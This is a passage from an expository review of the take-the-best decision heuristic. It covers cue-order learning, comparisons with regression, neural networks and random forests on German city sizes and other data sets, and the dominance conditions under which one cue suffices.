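They tested seven ways of doing this on the German cities. Each simulated person began with the nine cues in random order and answered 100 questions about random pairs, using the first cue that discriminated. After every answer she learned whether it was right and rearranged her cues. Todd and Dieckmann repeated this 10,000 times for each method, and then measured how accurate the resulting order would be on the whole set of cities:

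| How the person reorders her cues | Accuracy after 100 questions | Cues looked up per question |
|---|---|---|
| By association strengths, adjusted after each answer (the "delta rule") | 72.5% | 3.20 |
| By the share of right answers each cue has given so far | 72.4% | 3.21 |
| By right answers minus wrong answers so far | 72.1% | 3.01 |
| One place up or down, if the cue's tally justifies it | 71.9% | 3.04 |
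| One place up after a right answer, one down after a wrong one | 71.4% | 3.13 |
| To the front after a right answer | 70.2% | 2.87 |
| To the front after any answer (Take the Last) | 69.9% | 2.83 |
| *Random order, for comparison* | 70% | 3.34 |
| *True validity order, for comparison* | 74.2% | 4.23 |

Moving a cue straight to the front barely improves accuracy. The other five methods close between a third and three-fifths of the accuracy gap between a random order and the true validity order. The swapping method in the fifth row requires remembering only the current order. All seven methods also require looking up fewer cues than a random order does.

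However, the order they arrive at is not validity order. After 100 questions, even the people who tracked each cue's share of right answers had an order that correlated only .12 with the true ranking, because a cue builds up a record only when the search reaches it and it discriminates. "National capital" is relevant to about two questions in a hundred. If it starts near the bottom, cues that discriminate more often will usually settle those questions first, and people never learn that it is always right when it discriminates. After 10,000 questions, the people tracking shares matched the accuracy of true validity order, while those keeping a simple tally had reached only 73%.

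A complete tally would rank the cues by success rather than validity. If a person could check every cue on every pair, a cue's right answers minus its wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs, would be d(2v − 1), where d is the cue's discrimination rate and v is its validity. That is exactly twice the amount by which the cue's success rate exceeds guessing.

The problem is less serious when valid cues also discriminate often. Todd and Dieckmann found this in data on the life expectancy of mammals, where tracking shares reached 77.3% after 100 questions, close to the 78.2% of true validity order. The tally improved little with the change of environment. It reached 75.2%, about halfway between random order and validity order.

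Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016), in *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, came to a similar result with a different kind of learning. Their program makes up an order for the cues and a direction for each one, tries them out on a small sample of known pairs, and keeps the attempt if enough of the answers are right. Cues that helped in successful attempts then become more likely to appear early in later ones. On the German cities, the four leading cues were the Intercity stop, exposition site, football team and university, which are also the top four by success, though in a different order. The program predicted cities it had not seen better than ordinary take-the-best did. But it reaches each answer by a vote among many different orders and needs many trial runs to find them, so its results don't show that a good ranking can be found with little computation.

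Todd and Dieckmann point to studies by Lynn Hasher, Rose Zacks and others, who found that people remember how often things happen without trying to. This makes a mental counter more plausible, but remembering how often a word appeared on a list is easier than remembering how often a cue gave the right answer. An experiment by Lawrence and colleagues suggests that people track how often cues are right only roughly. They had 22 students predict which of two companies would have the higher share price, with feedback on 75 pairs, and then choose which cues they wanted to see for new pairs. Students chose the cues with validities of about .9 four times as often as those with validities of .71. Two of the cues had the same validity of .71, but when students could pick only one or two cues, they preferred the one that had tended to be right early in each block of training.

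Learning from feedback is therefore a good answer to the objection that finding any useful order takes tens of thousands of comparisons. It is a weaker defence of take-the-best, because someone who learns this way searches cues by some mixture of validity, discrimination rate and luck, rather than by validity alone. The simulations also assume that every answer gets prompt feedback. They change only the order of the cues, so the simulated people know from the start that having a football team is a sign of a larger city.

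### Small samples and hunches

That last piece of knowledge matters more than the order. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked how well take-the-best would do if a person knew only a few objects and estimated the cues' validities from them. With seven cities and nine cues, that takes 21 × 9 = 189 comparisons instead of 30,627.

Schmitt and Martignon use three cities to illustrate the danger of small samples. Hamburg is larger than Essen, and Essen is larger than Düsseldorf. Essen and Düsseldorf have one-letter licence plates, but Hamburg does not. The licence plate cue therefore has a validity of 0 among these three cities, although its validity is .75 across all 83. Someone who knew only these three would conclude that a one-letter plate indicates a smaller city.

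Katsikopoulos and colleagues ran the test on 19 environments, drawing between two and ten objects at random as the sample and repeating every draw 5,000 times. With numeric cues, take-the-best using the raw numbers predicted 74% of the new pairs correctly after a sample of seven objects, and 76% when the sample was half of the environment. It was the most accurate of the nine methods they tried with samples of three to ten objects, but tallying was slightly more accurate with samples of two.

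They then checked why some samples led to more accurate decisions than others, this time using take-the-best with cues split at the median. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with how closely the sample's validity order matched the true one (.2 or less at every sample size). It was much more strongly correlated with how many cue directions the sample got right (.6 to .7 for the smallest samples). Directions are also far easier to learn than the order. Two objects are enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten objects raise this to 80%.

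Cue order still matters somewhat, since take-the-best did better than the Minimalist, which used the same cue directions but searched the cues in random order. Having one of the better cues near the front seems to help. With a sample of eight objects, the most valid cue was ranked first about half the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Small samples also affect how validity should be calculated. The usual formula is R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong inferences a cue makes. Under this formula, a cue that was right the only time it discriminated gets a validity of 1 and ranks above a cue that was right nine times out of ten. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried (R + 1) / (R + W + 2), which reverses the order by giving the two cues .67 and .83. The correction matters most for methods that use the sizes of the validities. With two-object samples, it improved naive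 Bayes, which treats each cue as independent evidence and combines them all, from 50% to 58%.

This is the strongest of the replies to Juslin and Persson, because it requires almost no counting and still measures accuracy on new cases. But its best results come from raw numbers, where the first cue decides nearly every pair and the ranking of the other cues hardly matters. With samples of five to ten objects, every other method was at least five points less accurate, including take-the-best with split cues. The cues to German cities are all yes-or-no, so a person who knows only seven of those cities can't count on the same advantage.

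Katsikopoulos and colleagues then tested whether people could judge cues without a sample. They asked 50 students in Berlin about the direction of 51 cues from ten environments, for example whether a higher unemployment rate goes with more or less homelessness. The students got 67% of the directions right. The researchers then ran take-the-best using the majority's opinion on each direction and ranked the cues by the size of the majority, so that a cue on which 70% of students agreed came ahead of one on which 60% did.

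In seven of the environments this worked as well as counting. Take-the-best was right 68% of the time, the same as when it had learned from half of the objects. With a single student's directions and ranking instead of the majority's, it averaged 65%. In the other three environments, which concerned highway accidents, fuel consumption and the sleep of mammals, accuracy was 42%, worse than tossing a coin. Most students assumed, for instance, that a lower speed limit means fewer accidents, but in these data roads with lower limits had more.

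The researchers divided the environments into seven "intuitive" and three "counterintuitive" ones after seeing the students' answers, and a person relying on a hunch doesn't know which group her question belongs to. The fair figure for hunches is therefore the average over all ten environments, which was 60% for the majority's opinion, against 68% for counting. The students also had help, since someone else had already picked a short list of relevant cues for them to judge.

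### Orders from other people

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also mention that a person may not have to learn a ranking herself, because evolution, culture or other people can supply it. The ranking can then be easy to use even if it was hard to work out. A doctor, for example, can follow a published sequence of questions without repeating the research behind it.

If people get the cue order from evolution or from others, the rule can be easy for the person who uses it, as a theory of her thinking requires. Someone must still have worked out the order by counting, or found a decent one by trial and error. People can hand down weights too, so this favours take-the-best over its rivals less than it might seem to. For example, anyone could use the points for gold, silver and bronze at the 1908 Olympics as weights. An order is easier to remember and pass on than a list of numbers, but that is a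 modest advantage. Evolution can't have taught anyone about Intercity trains, so for questions like whether Hamburg or Cologne is larger, the ranking has to come from other people or from experience.

An inherited cue order is also specific to the reference class in which someone worked it out. Lee and Zhang calculated validities for cities in three more countries, and these differ a good deal from the German ones. Being a state capital has a validity of .77 in Germany but only .59 among American cities with more than 250,000 people, where many state capitals are fairly small. The validity of being the national capital falls from 1.00 to .69, because plenty of American cities are larger than Washington. The most valid American cue, having a major airport, isn't on the German list.

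## How accurate is take-the-best beside models that use every cue?

When Gigerenzer and Goldstein first tested take-the-best, they expected it to be simpler than multiple regression but slightly less accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, recall that audiences at talks expected a bigger loss. Experienced decision theorists consistently guessed five to ten percentage points, and nobody guessed that take-the-best would be ahead. These guesses were wrong, by an amount that depends a great deal on which models take-the-best is compared with and how many cases each method has to learn from.

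### The 1996 contest

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for rules that would do better than take-the-best. They picked five of the suggestions: tallying, weighted tallying, the unit-weight linear model, the weighted linear model and multiple regression.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying knowledge of the 83 German cities. Each person recognised between 0 and 83 cities and knew 0, 10, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of the cue values for those cities. For each of these 504 combinations, the simulation included 500 people who differed at random in which cities and facts they knew. When a person recognised only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one about 80% of the time, as with the Chicago students. Each person answered all 3,403 pairs, giving about 858 million answers for take-the-best alone.

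The five rivals used recognition as a tenth cue, so they had up to 20 values to look up for each question. Regression had an extra advantage because each simulated person had her own regression weights, calculated from the true populations of all 83 cities, including those she had never heard of. Where she didn't know a cue value, the program filled in the average of the values she did know for that cue.

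These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over all levels of recognition. The last column averages the five levels of cue knowledge from 10 to 100%:

| Rule | 10% of cue values known | 50% known | 100% known | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | .621 | .663 | .691 | .658 |
| Weighted tallying | .621 | .663 | .693 | .658 |
| Multiple regression | .625 | .657 | .694 | .657 |
| Tallying | .620 | .659 | .691 | .656 |
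| Minimalist | .619 | .650 | .674 | .647 |
| Take the Last | .619 | .646 | .675 | .645 |
| Weighted linear model | .623 | .623 | .625 | .623 |
| Unit-weight linear model | .621 | .621 | .622 | .621 |

Take-the-best tied with weighted tallying for the highest accuracy, and regression was a tenth of a percentage point behind. Take-the-best used 5.9 of the 20 cue values on average, while its rivals always used all the values the person knew. Gigerenzer and Goldstein declared it the winner because it was as accurate as any rival and faster.

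The two linear models are about 3.5 points behind because they can rank an unknown city above a recognised one. Most cities have more negative cue values than positive ones. Suppose a person knows that a city has a university and an Intercity stop but lacks the other seven features. The unit-weight model gives it 1 point for recognition, 2 for the positive values and −7 for the negative ones, a total of −4. A city she has never heard of gets only the −1 for not being recognised, so the model picks it. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both linear models choose the recognised city first, as take-the-best does, the gap disappeared, so it was not caused by using many reasons instead of one. The tallying rules never had this problem because they ignore negative values.

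Recognition also helps to explain why the top four are so close. The averages give equal weight to every number of recognised cities from 0 to 83, so a third of the questions pair two cities the person recognises, a third pair a recognised city with an unrecognised one, and a third pair two unrecognised ones. When neither city is recognised, every model guesses. When only one is, take-the-best and both tallying rules choose it. Those three rules can therefore differ only when both cities are recognised, and a five-point lead on those questions would add less than two points to the average.

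Broomell, Budescu and Por (2011), in *Pair-wise comparisons of multiple models*, describe this as a general problem with overall accuracy rates. Competing models often agree on most predictions, and a single rate for each model doesn't show how often they agree or which does better when they disagree. Broomell and colleagues recommend comparing models two at a time.

The contest also produced a less-is-more effect, in which less knowledge gives more accurate judgments. Accuracy with take-the-best peaked at about 77%, among people who had heard of only some of the cities. People who had heard of all the cities and knew every fact got about 74%. Recognition was right 80% of the time when it applied, but someone who has heard of every city cannot use it. The less-is-more effect depends on Gigerenzer and Goldstein's assumption that recognition stays about 80% reliable however many cities a person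 knows. They had measured that figure in only 26 students and did not control how many cities each student knew.

In their simulation, Gigerenzer and Goldstein supplied each cue's true validity (how reliable it was), calculated from the same 83 cities that the questions were about. The results therefore showed that a person who already has a good ranking of the cues loses almost no accuracy by stopping at the first one that discriminates. The simulation didn't test how accurate take-the-best is when people have to work out the ranking from some cities and then judge others.

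### Twenty data sets

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with models that use every cue on 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. The subjects included house prices, professors' salaries and how long mammals sleep. For each data set, they estimated the regression weights, validities and cue directions from a random half of the objects, then tested every method on pairs from the other half. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

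The table combines the averages that Todd and Gigerenzer published with others that Katsikopoulos and colleagues give for the same study. In the yes-or-no version, the researchers had split numerical cues into high and low:

| Method | Cues used | Fitting, yes-or-no cues | Generalisation, yes-or-no cues | Generalisation, raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
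| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% | – |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% | – |
| Naive Bayes | all | – | 73% | – |

Regression had the best fit of the four methods with a published figure, but its accuracy fell nine points on new objects, while that of take-the-best fell four. That left take-the-best three points ahead, using less than a third of the cues. This is the best-known result in its favour, and Gigerenzer and Brighton still presented it in 2009 as evidence that using less information can make predictions more accurate. Chance in how the data were split can't explain the lead, because the margin of error within each data set was at most 0.4 points. But that margin doesn't measure how the result would change with a different choice of 20 data sets.

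In the last column, where both methods used the raw numbers, regression gained eight points and take-the-best five, and they tied at 76%. Splitting a cue at the median lowers the accuracy of both methods, but it affects regression more because regression can use the size of the difference between two objects. Most people predicting house prices with regression would enter the floor area in square metres, so the tie is the fairer result. It is still a good result for take-the-best, which ignores the size of the difference even when it has the raw numbers.

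Even with yes-or-no cues, naive Bayes, which combines all the cues, beat take-the-best by two points. The 1999 study therefore supports the claim that one good reason predicted better than regression on simplified cues, but not the broader claim that one good reason predicts better than all the reasons together.

### Neural networks, stored examples and decision trees

Regression adds up the cues, and some critics thought that more flexible methods would do better. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, went back to the German cities with four methods that psychologists and computer scientists already used to model learning:

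- The nearest-neighbour method finds the stored pair of cities most similar to the new pair and gives the same answer.
- The generalised context model consults all the stored pairs, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
- A small neural network, with nine inputs and two units in its middle layer, adjusts its connections over 100 passes through the training pairs.
- C4.5 is a program that builds a decision tree, choosing at each step the question that best separates the cases.

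Each pair of cities was described by its differences on the nine cues, where +1 meant only the first city had the feature, −1 meant only the second did, and 0 meant a tie. In this test the simulated person had heard of every city, so recognition played no part. Each method learned from some share of the 6,806 possible comparisons (every pair in both orders) and then answered all of them.

Take-the-best was more accurate than the other methods when the training set was small and slightly less accurate when it included most of the pairs. The differences were small, and Chater and colleagues concluded that the city task is a poor way to tell these methods apart. They interpreted Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 1996 contest the same way, but they wrongly describe its rules as having learned from a subset of the cities.

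Chater and colleagues' test had a flaw that helped take-the-best's rivals. After a method had learned from 80% of the pairs, four out of five test questions were pairs it had already seen with the answers. A method that memorises its examples does well on such a test, even if it has learned little that applies to new cities. The researchers also tried many settings for the generalised context model and kept the one that scored best on the test, but they ran the neural network with the first settings they tried. Even their smaller training sets were generous, since a tenth of the comparisons would include each city about 16 times on average.

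Henry Brighton reran the comparison in 2006, testing the methods only on cities they had not learned from. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best then beat every rival at every sample size, and that Brighton found the same pattern in most of 20 data sets. The rivals included nearest neighbour, the decision-tree methods CART and C4.5, and a simple one-layer network that is essentially logistic regression (which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes).

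In one comparison, Brighton changed take-the-best so that it ranked cues by conditional validity instead of plain validity. The changed rule still decided by a single cue, but its accuracy on new cities fell to about the level of the complex methods. Take-the-best's advantage on the German cities therefore came from its crude way of ranking cues, and stopping at the first cue that discriminates was not enough to produce it.

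In *Fast and frugal forecasting*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) summarized evidence that take-the-best had equalled or beaten regression, neural networks, CART, and methods that store examples. Larger collections of data have since weakened that conclusion.

### Larger collections of data

Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, compared simple rules with logistic regression and CART on 63 data sets. The smallest had 13 objects and the largest 601, and they included sports, medicine, engineering and all 29 islands of the Galápagos. The simple rules compared raw numbers but used only which of the two was higher. When each method learned from half the objects and judged pairs from the other half, the average accuracies were:

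| Method | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Take-the-best with cues ranked by conditional validity | 74.3% |
| One cue only | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Here take-the-best no longer beats regression or decision trees but trails them by less than half a point, which hardly matters for most purposes. Ranking cues by plain validity and ranking them by conditional validity work equally well on average. In 22 of the data sets, the two rankings performed the same however many examples the methods had, usually because the first cue was a number that decided almost every pair. In 35, plain validity was better for at least part of the learning process and never worse. In four, the same was true of conditional validity, and in the last two each ranking was ahead at some point.

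The "one cue only" rule, which uses only the cue with the highest success in the training half, was surprisingly accurate. It was only 0.9 points behind take-the-best and 1.3 behind logistic regression, and it beat tallying, which uses every cue. Much of take-the-best's accuracy on data like these comes from finding one good numerical cue, and the remaining cues add little. The German cities are different because all their cues are yes-or-no, and even the best one leaves most pairs undecided.

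*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) added much stronger models to the comparison, using 56 data sets. These models included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin. On average, the simple rules were a few percentage points less accurate than the best-performing algorithm. In many data sets, though, a simple rule was the most accurate method for at least some training set sizes.

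This result replaces the claim that take-the-best matches or beats complex methods in general. Losing a few points of accuracy matters when accuracy is the only goal. Newer algorithms can't shrink the loss on these data sets, because take-the-best is compared with whichever algorithm does best, and adding more algorithms can't lower the best score.

### Weak rivals and borrowed data

Plain regression was a convenient comparison in the early contests, but not a strong one. In the data sets that Katsikopoulos and colleagues used, ten objects were on average 15% of the total, so half of a typical data set was only about 30 objects. Regression had to estimate a weight for each of seven or eight cues from those 30 or so objects. With so few, the weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

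Statisticians have a standard remedy. Ridge regression works like ordinary regression but penalises large weights, which pulls them all towards zero and makes them less sensitive to the particular cases in the sample. Chater and colleagues mention simulations on the German cities by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin, who tried ridge regression in 1999. With small amounts of data, it beat take-the-best. So did PROBEX, Juslin and Persson's own model, which judges a new case by its similarity to stored ones. A method that uses every cue can therefore do very well on a small sample if it keeps its weights under control. (Some researchers now treat simple heuristics as extreme versions of the same remedy.)

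In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) warn against drawing conclusions from a test of a single model, such as linear or logistic regression. They are criticizing researchers who test a complex model but no simple one, but the warning applies equally to a simple rule that has been compared with only one kind of regression. They also say they don't assume simple models will always perform better.

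The choice of data sets is harder to judge. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the judgments people make, so researchers use what they can find in textbooks, online collections and published studies. There is no obvious sign that they picked data to suit take-the-best, and regression textbooks are an unlikely source of such data. But someone had already decided which cues were worth recording, which a person starting from scratch would have to do herself. The collections also overlap. Most of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets came from two earlier studies, one of them by Şimşek, who in 2013 had compared simple rules with a linear rule in 51 environments. The large comparisons therefore provide less independent evidence than the number of data sets suggests.

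Averages over many data sets can also hide large losses. If simple rules are a few points behind on average but ahead in some data sets, they must be further behind than average in others. Someone who repeatedly makes one kind of decision, such as which patient to treat first, needs to know whether a simple rule does well on that kind of problem. An average of 74% over house prices, islands and football players doesn't show this. How well the rule does depends on the structure of the environment, such as how quickly the validities fall from one cue to the next.

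### From a handful of cases to several hundred

With only a few cases to learn from, the evidence favours rules that need nothing but cue directions. Şimşek and Buckmann worked out why directions are so quick to learn. Suppose a cue has validity v, and a person has seen one pair on which it differs, along with the right answer. She has the cue's direction right with probability v. On a new pair where the cue differs, she then answers correctly with probability

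v² + (1 − v)².

The first term covers the cases where she has the direction right and the cue is right. The second covers the cases where she has the direction wrong and the cue would have misled her, so the two errors cancel. For the football cue, with v = .87, her accuracy is 77%. If she sees three such pairs and goes with the majority, it rises to 84%, close to the 87% she would get if she knew the direction. Whatever the cue's validity, a single pair gives her at least 83% of the accuracy the cue can provide.

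Learning the order of two cues takes longer. Suppose their validities are p and q, with p higher, and the cues make their errors independently. A learner who has seen one pair of cities that differ on both cues ranks the cues correctly with probability ½ + ½(p − q). For the football team and the Intercity stop (.87 and .78), that is 54.5%, barely above chance. Ranking them wrongly reduces accuracy only slightly, though, because cues that are hard to rank are nearly equal in validity.

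This gives tallying an early advantage, because it needs only the cues' directions, not their order. In Şimşek and Buckmann's tests, it was generally the most accurate method with very few training pairs. Katsikopoulos and colleagues had found in 2010 that take-the-best with raw numbers was the best method for samples of three to ten objects, but they had tested tallying only with split cues. Şimşek and Buckmann removed that handicap by letting tallying compare the raw numbers too. They also used each object in only one pair, so that every pair was new evidence, while Katsikopoulos and colleagues used every possible pair in a sample, which is 45 pairs for ten objects.

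Plain regression was a poor choice at this stage in both studies. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that regression on raw numbers needed six objects to overtake the Minimalist and nine to overtake tallying. With split cues and up to ten objects, it never overtook the Minimalist. Neither study included ridge regression, so Persson and Juslin's result still counts against any claim that simple rules are the best available for small samples. Tallying uses every cue and ignores only their weights, so its success has little to do with ignoring cues. *On Learning Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2017) describes a wider family of rules that includes both tallying and take-the-best, so nobody has to choose between the two.

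With samples of a few dozen objects, half of a typical data set, take-the-best is about as accurate as logistic regression or a single decision tree. It overtakes tallying on average, because with this many cases it can find a good first cue. A random forest or a support vector machine can often gain a few more points, but the gain isn't guaranteed for any particular problem.

The evidence covers only up to a few hundred objects. Half of Şimşek and Buckmann's largest data set is about 300, and only 11 of their 63 data sets are large enough to contribute to the learning curves at 100 training pairs. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that almost any flexible method can reproduce whatever pattern of answers take-the-best gives. With enough cases, such a method should at least match take-the-best, and it should be more accurate wherever the later cues could have corrected the first one's mistakes.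 That never happened in Brighton's tests on the German cities, but there were only 83 cities to learn from.

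## In which environments is one cue enough?

Ignoring the later cues does no harm if they could never have changed the answer. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that this is so for yes-or-no cues when the weights are noncompensatory, each being larger than the sum of all those after it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If a person using take-the-best searches the cues in the order of such weights, she always makes the same choice as someone using the weighted additive rule. The proof is short:

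1. Before the first cue that discriminates, both options have the same values, so those cues add the same amount to both sums.
2. The first cue that discriminates adds its weight, w, to one option's sum and nothing to the other's. Call the option that gains A and the other B.
3. B catches up most if it has a positive value on every later cue and A has none. B then gains the sum of the later weights, which is less than w.
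4. A therefore always has the higher sum, and A is also the choice under take-the-best. If no cue discriminates, the sums are equal and both people guess.

Suppose A has a positive value only on the first of four cues, and B has positive values on the other three. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, A has the higher weighted total, 8 to 7. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, B has the higher total, 6 to 4, but take-the-best still picks A.

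Take-the-best and a weighted sum of the cues rarely disagree, even when the weights break the condition. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 different combinations, which make 120 pairs. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two rules pick opposite options in only three of them, and the weighted sums tie in another five.

Şimşek points out in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* that the theorem holds however the weights were chosen, so it covers predictions about new objects as well as fitting. But it guarantees only that the two rules agree, so if the weights are poor, both rules will make the same errors. The theorem also requires the order of the cues by validity, which take-the-best uses, to match their order by weight, and the two orders may differ when cues overlap. It fails for raw numbers, because a large deficit on the second cue can outweigh a slight lead on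 the first.

### Pairs that any sensible weights would settle

The theorem applies only when the weights meet a strict condition. Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule also agree when one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The weighted additive rule then picks the dominant option under any positive weights, and take-the-best picks it under any order of the cues.

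Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition that applies to many more pairs. It requires only that one option's running total of cue values never falls below the other's, and is higher at some point. For example, take A = (1, 0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 1), with the most important cue first:

| | After cue 1 | After cue 2 | After cue 3 | After cue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's running total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
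| B's running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither option dominates the other in the ordinary sense, but each of B's positive values comes after one of A's that matters at least as much. If T₁ to T₄ are an option's running totals, its weighted sum is

(w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + (w₃ − w₄)T₃ + w₄T₄.

If the weights never increase from one cue to the next and none is negative, all four multipliers are zero or positive. An option whose running total is at least as high as the other's at every cue therefore can't have a lower sum. Here A leads by (w₁ − w₂) + (w₃ − w₄), so the two options tie if and only if w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄.

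Craig Kirkwood and Rakesh Sarin introduced this idea in 1985. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006) used it in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* to explain why take-the-best does so well. In their example, the members of a committee filling a job may agree on which qualities matter most but not on exact weights. If one candidate cumulatively dominates the rest, they can choose that candidate without agreeing on the weights. Take-the-best always finds that candidate, because the first cue on which two candidates differ is also the first point at which one running total exceeds the other.

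Of the 120 possible pairs with four cues, ordinary dominance settles 65 and cumulative dominance settles 110. With three cues, cumulative dominance settles all but one of the 28 pairs, (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1). Take-the-best picks the first option and tallying picks the second. Baucells Alibés and colleagues compared the largest possible loss in value under each rule, with weights that add up to 1. Take-the-best loses at most 1/3, when the weights are equal, while tallying can lose almost 1 if nearly all the weight is on the first cue. This is a good reason to trust the first cue when someone knows the order of importance but nothing about the sizes of the weights. The comparison assumes, though, that a weighted sum gives the true value of each option, without noise.

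Şimşek measured how often these conditions hold in 51 real data sets. The weights came from a regression that penalises large weights, fitted each time to objects outside the pair in question. These are the average shares of pairs:

| | Cues split at the median | Raw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One option dominates, or the two match on every cue | 51% | 25% |
| One option cumulatively dominates, or the two match on every cue | 87% | 58% |
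| The first discriminating cue agrees with the weighted additive rule | 93% | 83% |

Noncompensatory weights were much rarer. With split cues, they appeared in an average of 17% of the fitted rules, and almost never in 32 of the 51 data sets. Martignon and Hoffrage had earlier found them in three of 20 data sets, counting only cases where the weights also followed take-the-best's order. The theorem therefore explains only a small part of take-the-best's accuracy. Most of the agreement comes from pairs in which the later cues would not have overturned the first anyway.

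Two things make these figures look better for take-the-best than they are. Şimşek's one-cue rule used the cue order and directions already estimated by the regression. Splitting the cues also lowered the weighted rule's accuracy from 79% to 74%, which made it easier to match. When the cues were left as raw numbers, the one-cue rule averaged 93.5% of the weighted rule's accuracy, but in the worst data set it reached only about half. Cumulative dominance doesn't favour take-the-best over tallying, since tallying leads to the same choice or, at worst, a tie.

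### Weights, correlations and noise

To find out where the rules part ways, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, derived formulas for their accuracy with three numerical cues. The criterion in each environment is a weighted sum of the cues plus random noise. They measure a cue's strength by its correlation with the criterion, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, instead of by its validity. Their version of take-the-best skips a cue if the two options differ on it by less than half a standard deviation (a measure of spread). Equal weighting adds up the values of all three cues. These are some of the results, when the person knows the correct order of the cues:

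| Cues' correlations with the criterion | Correlation between cues | Take-the-best | Equal weighting | Top cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8, .4, .2 | .1 | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| .8, .4, .2 | .5 | 76% | 69% | 80% |
| .4, .4, .2 | .1 | 66% | 68% | 63% |
| .4, .4, .2 | .5 | 64% | 63% | 63% |
| .2, .2, .2 | .1 | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| .1, .05, .025 | .1 | 54% | 53% | 53% |

Take-the-best does best in the first row, where one cue is much stronger than the others and the cues overlap little. In the second row the cues overlap more, and using the top cue alone beats take-the-best by four points. The second cue's correlation with the criterion (.4) is fully explained by its overlap with the first cue (.8 × .5), so the second cue adds no information beyond the first. A person using this version of take-the-best ignores a small but useful difference on the top cue and turns to cues that add nothing.

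Equal weighting is ahead when the cues are about equally strong and don't overlap much. If k cues have an average correlation of r with the criterion and c with each other, their average correlates with the criterion at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

If three standardized cues each correlate .2 with the criterion and .1 with one another, their average correlates .32 with the criterion. If the cues correlate .5 with one another, that figure is only .24. Averaging cancels out the cues' separate errors, but overlapping cues tend to make the same errors.

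Noise makes all the differences between the rules smaller. In the last row, the cues are so weak that every rule performs close to chance. In a further simulation, take-the-best and equal weighting made the same choice in 79% of pairs when the cues correlated at .1, and in 88% when they correlated at .5. A person who picks the wrong rule will therefore often get the same answer as the right rule would give.

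Hogarth and Karelaia also calculated how the rules would have done in 54 environments from experiments in which people judged something from three cues. They called an environment noncompensatory if each cue's correlation with the criterion was larger than the sum of all the smaller ones:

| Type of environment | Number | Take-the-best | Equal weighting | Take-the-best with cues in random order |
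|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9 | 71% | 80% | 70% |
| Unequal but compensatory | 19 | 73% | 77% | 68% |
| Noncompensatory | 26 | 77% | 74% | 67% |

Equal weighting beats take-the-best by nine points where the weights are equal, while take-the-best wins by only three in the environments that suit it. Take-the-best loses even there if the cues are in random order. Most of these environments had uncorrelated cues, which helps equal weighting. Experimenters also designed many of them, so the numbers in the second column don't show how common each type is in ordinary life.

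Hogarth and Karelaia also compared take-the-best with equal weighting on four real data sets in *Regions of rationality* (2006). For economics PhD programmes, where the three cues were almost equally strong, equal weighting picked the better of two programmes 86% of the time and take-the-best 80%. For digital cameras, where the cues differed more in strength and overlapped little, take-the-best led by 79% to 76%. Both results fit the map. However, take-the-best used cues split at the median, while equal weighting used the raw numbers. When both used split cues, take-the-best was ahead in all four data sets by one or two percentage points, because equal weighting often produced a tie and had to guess. Using take-the-best to break those ties removed nearly all of the difference. Much of take-the-best's six-point deficit on PhD programmes therefore came from discarding the detail in the cues.

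### Would a longer search change the answer?

Lee and Zhang studied whether someone who has found one discriminating cue should keep searching. They tested two regularities that could justify stopping. One is diminishing returns, where cues found later carry less weight. The other is correlated information, where later cues tend to point the same way as earlier ones.

One way to add up evidence from several cues is to give each cue a weight of log(v / (1 − v)), where v is its validity. For German cities, this is about 2.3 for "exposition site", 1.9 for football and 1.3 for the Intercity stop. Football and the Intercity stop can together outweigh "exposition site", so these weights aren't noncompensatory. Whether it is safe to stop at the first cue depends on how often the later cues oppose it.

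A single cue usually doesn't contradict the other cues combined. "Exposition site" favours the same city as the others in 26.0% of pairs and the other city in 2.4%. The football cue agrees with the rest in 21.7% of pairs and disagrees in 8.3%. The exception is "industrial belt", which disagrees more often than it agrees (18.9% against 11.0%), but it is near the bottom of the order, so it decides few pairs.

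For each pair of cities, Lee and Zhang calculated how many more cues a person would need to check before there was less than a 5% chance that checking all the cues would reverse her decision. Stuttgart and Paderborn, for example, first differ on "exposition site", which favours Stuttgart. If later cues were as likely to favour Paderborn as Stuttgart, she would need to check one more. When Lee and Zhang took into account that cues tend to agree, a reversal was very unlikely.

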